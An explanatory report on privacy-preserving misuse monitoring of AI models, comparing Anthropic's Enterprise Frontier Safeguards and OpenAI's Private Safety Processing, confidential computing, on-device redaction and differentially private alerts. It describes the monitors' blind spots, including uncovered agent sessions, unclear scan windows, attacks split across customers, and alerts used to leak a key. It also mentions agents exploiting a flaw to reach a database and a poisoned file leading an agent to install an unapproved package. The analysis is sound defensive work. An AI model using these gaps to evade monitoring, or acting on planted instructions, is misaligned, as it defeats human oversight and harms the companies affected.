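Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Anthropic normally stores prompts and answers under its 30-day rule. Under EFS, the customer supplies storage at Amazon or Google, decides who may open it and encrypts the data with its own keys. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the inputs and outputs move to this storage and the temporary copies are then promptly deleted.

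The software then looks for patterns across requests. According to Anthropic, these include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security reports that the beta also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. If the customer reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in that provider's environment.

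It is unclear how far back the software looks. Metz mentions "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. The software probably looks back further than 15 minutes, because a scan that short would miss an attacker who takes one step a day, and Anthropic would have little reason to require 30 days of storage. In September Anthropic called the period a "rolling window" but, as Help Net Security pointed out, did not give its length.

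When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This contains the category of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it from the storage account or through an API, and add it to the system that gathers the company's other alerts. The team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but cannot open the transcripts.

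The published accounts don't explain how the customer's staff can read the transcripts they review. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation describes a storage format that staff cannot read directly, yet Abdullahi describes them reviewing transcripts. They may have to look up the identifiers in the company's application logs, or open the records with a separate tool. A company that keeps no such logs should find out how its staff would read the records before it relies on the review.

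EFS also misses some agent activity. Exame reports that it covers requests through the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for developers, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. Anthropic still checks individual requests, which matters because scanning stored records cannot stop an action.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills for storing, reading and writing the data. Storage should be cheap. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and each produces 20 megabytes of records, 30 days of records take up 6 terabytes, or about $140 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Staff time for reviewing flagged prompts costs far more. If the software flags 1,000 harmless prompts a month and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours, more than a full-time analyst works in a month.

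### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took a similar approach a little earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and OpenAI began rolling it out in September. Customers with zero data retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

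In both versions, OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a suspicious pattern, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, appeal, and choose to share content with OpenAI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes one exception to the rule that OpenAI's staff never see the content. OpenAI keeps and manually reviews images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

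| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in an option under development |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the analysis | Automated Anthropic software, which the cloud provider operates on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI's automated systems |
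| Who reviews an alert | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| What the customer learns | Category of harm, case status, transcript identifiers | The full alert |
| What the provider learns | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata | Category and severity |

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed further apart. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved close to OpenAI's position. Both designs still store the text, and "zero retention" describes only the provider's side.

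False positives could be hard to resolve under OpenAI's arrangement. Suppose a bank has an agent attack the bank's own systems to test them, and the software reports a severe cyberattack. OpenAI has only the category and severity, so it can't tell that the bank authorised the test. The bank can appeal, but to prove its case it may have to share some of the material it chose this system to protect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

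OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September that might have answered such questions. No public version seems to have appeared by late November, although OpenAI may have given one to customers.

### Hiding the text from the machine's operator

Under both systems, the model has to process the prompt to answer it. Encryption normally protects data on a disk or in transit, but the server decrypts it in memory before working on it. An administrator with enough access could copy the text at that moment, whatever the company has promised about storage.

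OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to prevent this through confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the feature on 29 September and on 25 November announced a test with a small group of customers. OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha version without a price. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details or who was testing it.

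*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system of this kind. The system runs the model in a virtual machine on an Intel processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys it manages itself, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The accelerator, an NVIDIA H100, has a similar protected mode, and the processor and accelerator encrypt the data that passes between them.

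The customer also needs evidence that the server really works this way, since a dishonest operator could run an ordinary machine and claim otherwise. Remote attestation supplies that evidence before the customer sends a prompt:

1. When the server starts, it creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected machine.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
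3. A verification service, separate from the model provider, checks the statement and signs the result.
4. The customer's software checks that signature, compares the fingerprint with the published one and confirms that the key belongs to this server.
5. Only then does it encrypt the prompt, in a form that only the protected machine can decrypt.

A gateway can still route the encrypted requests, though it cannot read them. The server erases the decrypted prompt and its working data before it sends the answer, because an attacker can reconstruct prompts from the intermediate results that language models keep in memory.

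In tests with Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, *OpenPcc* added less than 10 percent to the accelerator's main computation time. Attestation takes longer, but the gateway can reuse the result across requests. In the paper's measurements, reusing it for a reasonable time reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request. If attestation took two seconds and the result were reused for 500 requests, it would add an average of four milliseconds to each.

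These figures cover only the overhead that *OpenPcc* adds on top of the protected hardware. The hardware itself also slows processing, so the total slowdown compared with an ordinary server is larger. The most capable models are far bigger than Llama 3's eight-billion-parameter version and need many accelerators, so their overhead could differ.

Still, the alternatives are much slower. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the customer wouldn't have to trust the hardware. But THOR, a homomorphic system that *OpenPcc* cites, generates about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate, a guard that writes 195 tokens per check, like StepGuard, would take about 16 minutes to judge one tool call.

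### What the customer still has to trust

Confidential computing replaces trust in the provider's staff with trust in the chip makers. If Intel's or NVIDIA's hardware has a flaw, or somebody steals the keys used to sign the statements, a false statement could look genuine. It helps if the company that vouches for the hardware does not also run the service. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's Private Cloud Compute because Apple designs the chips, certifies them and operates the service.

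The fingerprint proves which program is running, but someone has to check what that program does. Apple publishes the programs that run on its servers but only part of their source code, according to *OpenPcc*, and neither Google nor Anthropic has published programs or code for its own confidential design. *OpenPcc* meets all seven of the paper's criteria, but its developers chose them. It is also the only commercially deployable design in the comparison that outsiders can rebuild completely from source.

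Even a server that works as promised can run a model that follows planted instructions. *OpenPcc* excludes prompt injection from the attacks it protects against. In the poisoned-file example, the protected server would correctly compute the agent's decision to install the unapproved package, and nobody at the provider could see it.

If a provider can't read the prompts, its misuse monitor has to run inside the protected hardware too and send out only a limited signal. Customers would want to inspect the monitor's code, because even a small signal can carry secrets. For example, an alert that gives one of eight categories and one of four severity levels carries up to five bits, so a malicious monitor could leak a 128-bit key in 26 alerts. But publishing the whole monitor would let attackers practise evading it. A provider could instead publish only the small program that limits what leaves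 the machine, and let an independent auditor examine the misuse detector in private.

Updates make this harder because every change to the software changes its fingerprint, and somebody has to approve the new version before customers accept it. This could delay a change the provider urgently needs to stop an attack. If the provider keeps its detection rules outside the fingerprint, it can change them quickly, but attestation no longer shows which rules are running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges and calls the field an open area of exploration.

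### Removing personal data on the device

A company can also remove sensitive details before the records leave the laptop. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model for this, and companies can run it on their own machines because OpenAI has released its weights. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* mentions logs and internal records among the texts the model can clean.

OpenAI started from a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels each token. The labels mark names, contact details, addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and access keys. The model uses the words on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish, for example, a price from part of a bank account number. OpenAI trained it on public and artificial text. The surrounding program can then replace the marked passages with placeholders.

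OpenAI uses the filter to clean ChatGPT conversations before outside contractors rate them, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media. OpenAI concedes that the filter makes mistakes. It can miss unusual identifiers, and the remaining text can still point to a particular person. The contractors also receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may reveal where the user lives. The article gives no error rates. Agent logs are full of code and command output, so a rate measured on ordinary conversations wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

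Even a low error rate can be a problem because agent logs contain the same text many times. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of passwords, and one password appears in 97 stored requests, as in the earlier example of a file opened early in a task. If each miss were independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through would be 86 percent. But the text around the password is nearly the same each time, so the filter would probably catch almost all of the copies or almost none. A program on the laptop can reduce the risk by removing every later copy of a secret once the filter has found it.

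Redaction can also remove the evidence of an attack. In AgentRedBench, some attacks changed the recipient of a message. If the filter replaces every address with the same placeholder, a central monitor can't detect that the reply is going to a stranger. Numbered placeholders, such as "address 1" for the customer and "address 2" for the attacker, solve this within one record.

The company can recognise the attacker's address on several laptops by having each laptop turn addresses into codes with a shared secret key, so that the same address always gives the same code. But anyone who obtains the key can compute the codes for a list of known addresses and see which ones match the laptops' codes.

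The filter also leaves in confidential information that isn't personal. For example, it might remove the directors' names and phone numbers from an acquisition memo but leave in the plan to buy a competitor. It would also leave in most source code.

### Sending one bit

A laptop can send only a suspicion score for each agent instead of cleaned text. In the earlier example, misbehaviour raised each agent's score by half a standard deviation, and adding up the scores of 100 misbehaving agents detected the attack 97 percent of the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

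Suppose each laptop keeps its score and sends only one bit, which is 1 if the score is above the normal median and 0 otherwise. A harmless agent sends a 1 half the time, so 100 harmless agents send 50 1s on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The service raises an alarm at 66 or more. A misbehaving agent sends a 1 about 69 percent of the time, so 100 of them send 69 1s on average and set off the alarm 79 percent of the time.

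A single bit reveals much less than a transcript, but it still says something about one employee's agent. Differential privacy can limit how much. A method of reporting satisfies it at level ε if, for any two values *x* and *x*′ that the employee's data could have, and for any report:

Pr(report | *x*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(report | *x*′)

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, any report is at most about 2.7 times as likely with one value as with another. The laptop can achieve this by sending the true bit 73 percent of the time and the opposite bit otherwise. If somebody receives a 1, the chance that the score was above the median rises only from 50 to 73 percent.

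The random answers cancel out in a large group, but they also weaken the signal. A misbehaving agent now sends a 1 only 59 percent of the time, and detection among 100 agents falls to 9 percent. The service needs about 800 participating agents to get back to 97 percent.

| What the service receives | Detection with 100 agents | Agents needed for 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 97% | 100 |
| One bit each | 79% | about 160 |
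| One bit each, randomised on the laptop at ε = 1 | 9% | about 800 |
| Only the total of the true bits, randomised once at ε = 1 | about 74% | about 170 |

Most of the loss in the third row comes from every laptop adding its own randomness. If a trusted program collects the true bits, adds them up and randomises only the total, it needs far less noise, because one agent can change the total by at most one. A server with confidential computing could run that program, and customers could use attestation to check that it releases only the randomised total. Their privacy would then depend on the hardware as well as the mathematics.

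The privacy guarantee also weakens with each report. If a laptop sends a freshly randomised bit every day at ε = 1, the values of ε add up in the worst case and reach 30 after 30 days, which is practically no protection. A company therefore has to choose between frequent reports and strong privacy.

Small groups remain hard to detect even when the service knows which agents belong together. In the earlier example with stronger signals, adding the full scores of the right five agents detected them 92 percent of the time. If each agent sends only one bit, five harmless agents all send a 1 about 3 percent of the time, so even five 1s can't justify an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If each laptop sends a 1 only for scores well above the median, the detection rate recovers to about 73 percent. But randomising those bits at ε = 1 makes detection impossible again at that false-alarm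 rate, because noise alone produces five 1s more than 0.1 percent of the time.

One-bit reports have a security advantage over unlimited scores because a hostile laptop can change the total by only one. With unlimited scores, it could send a huge number to cause a false alarm or a negative number to hide an attack. But an analyst who receives an alarm learns only that something is wrong in the group. To find out what, the company still has to fetch records from the laptops.

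### What the provider can no longer do

A provider that can't read the flagged text can't easily improve its detector. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier missed and found out why it missed them. Under EFS, customers review the alerts and report back. If they mark each alert as right or wrong, Anthropic can estimate the detector's false-positive rate, but it can't see why harmless work looked suspicious. Anthropic also promises not to train classifiers on the data. Missed attacks are a bigger problem, since they produce no Safety Case for anyone to review.

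Customers can make up for some of this by sharing selected records or writing artificial examples that reproduce a mistake. They may also judge alerts better than the provider could because they know their employees' permissions, and that knowledge was decisive in Snowflake's trial. But a small company with eligible data may have nobody to review alerts at night, and a Safety Case doesn't help if nobody reads it. In CBINEWS's article, Gogia says that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

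The customer may also be the wrong reviewer, because an employee on the security team who is misusing the agent might be the one who receives the alert. EFS gives some protection against this because Anthropic also gets an alert, and Private Safety Processing does so by sending a signal to OpenAI. A customer who controls the keys could also withdraw them and stop the scans. The provider would have to notice this quickly and refuse further requests.

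Patterns that cross several customers are the hardest to find. Suppose an attacker steals access keys from ten companies and uses each company's keys for one step of an attack, and each step raises the suspicion score by one standard deviation. At an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a service that could connect all ten steps would detect the attack 53 percent of the time, while one that searched each company's records separately would detect it only 3 percent of the time.

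The provider still has metadata from all ten customers, so it might notice that ten companies received similar alerts in the same week. This works only if some of the steps look suspicious enough to cause an alert. Customers could also share coded versions of suspicious addresses, as with the laptops above, but competitors may hesitate to reveal that they are under attack.

Both companies limit these systems to eligible business customers, whose identity they can check, so the loss is smaller than it would be if everyone could use them. The 3,500 accounts that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's answers were fraudulent, and such accounts would presumably not qualify for EFS. Checking identity does not help against stolen keys, though.

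### Which claims outsiders can test

No independent test of the detection claims for EFS or Private Safety Processing seems to have been published. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS privately, according to Abdullahi. The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement helped design EFS, and they mostly praise it for who controls the data. Anthropic and OpenAI have published no figures on how many attacks their systems catch that a check on each request would miss.

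Private Inference is at an earlier stage. Faisal expects security researchers to look for gaps in its attestation, but they can do little until OpenAI releases enough detail. *OpenPcc*'s speed measurements come from its own developers, but others can repeat them because the code is public and runs on hardware that anyone can buy.

Companies can test Privacy Filter by marking by hand the sensitive passages in a few hundred pages of their own agent logs, then counting how many the filter misses and how many harmless passages it removes. The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't need such a test because it follows from the mathematics, but an outsider should still check that the software randomises the bits and counts repeated reports.

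With Anthropic's permission, a customer can also test EFS from the outside. The customer could split a harmless mock attack among several sessions and accounts, spread the steps over hours in one trial and weeks in another, and see which trials produce a Safety Case. This would measure the detection rate for the customer's own kind of work and help show how far back the scans go.
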